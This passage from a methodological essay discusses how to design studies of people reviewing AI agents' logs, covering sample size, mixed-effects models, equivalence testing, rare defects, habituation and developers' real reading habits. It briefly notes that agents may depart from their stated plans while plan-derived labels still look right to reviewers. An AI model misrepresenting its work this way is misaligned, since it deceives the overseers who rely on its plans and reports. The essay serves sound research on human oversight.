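Having each person judge more runs soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, the study would need at least 46 people per condition even if each judged thousands of runs.

Existing studies are much smaller. *AgentGUI* had eight participants, Sheng and colleagues had 12, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 in each of their studies, and Hossain and colleagues had 20 per interface. Small samples are common in human-computer interaction research. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at leading venues such as the CHI conference.

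If the ledger reduces unsafe approvals by 8.3 points, a study with 20 people per condition and a correlation of 0.1 has only about a 22% chance of detecting the reduction. In the *AgentGUI* and DiLLS studies and the final Magentic-UI study, each participant used both interfaces, so fewer participants were needed. The four-version study could do the same, but people who had just read a raw log would know what labels can leave out and might open more groups as a result.

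Even 114 people may be too few. The 8.3-point difference is an uncertain estimate and comes from consequence statements, not purpose labels. If the true difference were half as large, each condition would need about 1,900 independent decisions, or nearly 480 people after the same correction. Testing all three neighbouring pairs at a stricter significance level would also raise the requirement from 114 to about 150 people.

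### Readers and scenarios both vary

Scenarios vary as well as readers, and some of the silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were much harder to catch than others. If every faulty run contained a public link, researchers would learn a lot from 683 decisions about how well readers catch public links, but little about how well they catch missing invoices.

A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of variation. For each decision, it estimates the log-odds of a miss, the natural logarithm of the chance of missing the problem divided by the chance of catching it:

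log-odds of a miss = baseline + effect of the version + reader's offset + scenario's offset

Suppose an average reader with a raw log misses 32.5% of average problems, a log-odds of −0.73. If a reader's carelessness adds 0.7 and a hard scenario adds another 0.7, the log-odds rise to 0.67, a 66% chance of a miss. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger multiplied the odds of an unsafe approval by 0.61, which subtracts 0.49 from the log-odds. That would reduce the careless reader's chance of missing the hard problem from 66% to 54%, and the average reader's chance of missing an average problem from 32.5% to 23%.

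The offsets are random effects, meaning that the model treats these readers and scenarios as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* argues for this in research on logic puzzles, where researchers want conclusions about all puzzles of a kind, not only the ones they used.

Hossain and colleagues included such offsets for participants and scenarios. With these offsets, some scenarios can be harder than others, but the ledger's effect on the odds is the same in all of them. Labels might help readers find a missing file but not a public link. Random slopes would let the effect of the version vary between scenarios. Without them, the interval around the average effect may be too narrow.

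The study therefore needs many scenarios as well as many readers. The calculation of 114 people does not account for differences between scenarios. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 words each, though that number does not apply directly to decisions about logs.

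Researchers can use simulation to estimate how likely a study is to detect an effect. They choose plausible values for every part of the model, generate thousands of artificial studies and count how many detect the effect. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests this approach for small samples and for yes-or-no outcomes that are rare or very common. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* describes software for it and advises researchers to report the number of scenarios and the smallest effect they considered worth finding.

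### When can a study conclude that grouping makes no difference?

A small study can miss a real difference between two versions, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that they work equally well. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends deciding in advance which differences would be too small to matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. With a margin of five percentage points, researchers test whether the data rule out an advantage of five points or more for grouping, and then do the same for the raw log. They can claim equivalence only if the data rule out both.

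Hossain and colleagues show why the margin matters. After statistical adjustment, participants' approval rate for legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the interval ran from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The researchers therefore did not claim that the two were equivalent within five points.

The margin should depend on how much harm a missed problem would do. If 10 in 1,000 runs contain a problem, a five-percentage-point difference in the miss rate means one extra missed problem in every 2,000 runs. That might be acceptable if the problem is a misplaced invoice, but not if it is a payroll file made public.

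Demonstrating equivalence can take more people than finding a difference. If readers truly missed 32.5% of problems with both versions, a study with a margin of five percentage points would need about 1,500 independent decisions per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With the same correction as before, that is 376 people per condition. A margin of 8.3 points would require about 136 people per condition.

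### Rare problems and habituation

Readers will probably be more alert if half of their runs contain a problem than if only one in a hundred does. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured a similar difference by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases screened showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but if anything, the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

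An organisation could slip prepared runs into its normal review of agents' work in the same way. It would have to keep approvals of these runs from having real effects, just as Evans and colleagues had to invent patient records and keep the cases out of official reports. Evans and colleagues also could not choose which radiologist read which case, so they analysed all 14 radiologists as if they were one reader.

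Comparing all four versions like this would be impractical. If 1% of runs contained a problem, 683 decisions about faulty runs would require 68,300 runs per condition. Planting more problems would change what the researchers want to measure. When *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a simulated screening task, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled. The main comparison therefore has to be done in a laboratory, with a smaller field study checking one or two of its results.

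A single session also cannot show what happens over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the agents' code quality. If it improved, more approvals and fewer comments could have been reasonable.

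Habituation could affect the four versions differently. Readers of a collapsed log may open many groups on the first day and almost none after three months. They would then be relying almost entirely on the labels, so the results for the labels-only version could indicate how the collapsed log will perform over time. Researchers could test this by inviting the same readers back over several weeks.

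### Who should the readers be?

A person who gives an agent a task knows what she wanted, including preferences she never wrote down. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told participants to imagine that they had set the tasks themselves, but imagining this cannot give them those preferences. Participants in the *MUSE* study wrote their own prompts, but each person's agent then did something different, so the researchers could not plant the same problem for everyone. As a compromise, participants in a new study could look through a set of files, decide who should have access to them and write the request, then see an agent run prepared in advance that fits most such requests.

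Expertise can matter as much as the interface. In the *MUSE* study, the two self-described experts in agents in the raw-log group succeeded in all four of their tasks, while the other three people in that group succeeded in one of six. Non-experts with the layered summaries succeeded in five of six. The numbers are tiny, and people had different tasks and models, but the results suggest that grouping might help novices more. A study with equal numbers of experts and novices needs about four times as many people to detect such a difference in benefit as to detect an average effect of the same size.

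### Reading habits that a laboratory misses

Laboratory studies usually give people a log and ask them to judge it, but the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* often did not read logs. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at logs did so briefly. Some became suspicious only when a run took unusually long. A study that shows every log only after the run, without its duration, removes that cue.

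After a run, the developers often relied on something other than the record of actions:

- Some treated the plan as a reliable account of the work. One said, "I just look at the plan." Labels copied from a plan would look right to these readers even if the agent had departed from it.
- Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and read the results instead of the code.
- Some made quick spot checks, for instance to see whether the agent had missed an important file.
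- In unfamiliar fields, some trusted the agent because they could not judge its work. One gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed.

How closely the developers checked also depended on the stakes. One read every line of code for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they had to review its work again, because the fix might have changed something else. A laboratory study with one decision per run leaves out this repeated reading, when people may be most tempted to skim.

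Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, and all described their own habits, so the interviews do not show how common each habit is. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip the log. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported skipping an agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

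A more realistic study would give readers the finished files, the plan, any test results and other work to do, and let them decide whether to open the log. Researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to each version, not just those who opened the log, which would make an effect of the log's format harder to detect. If only half of the readers opened it, and the format reduced missed problems by 8.3 points among them, the overall reduction would be about four points, and the study would need roughly four times as many people.
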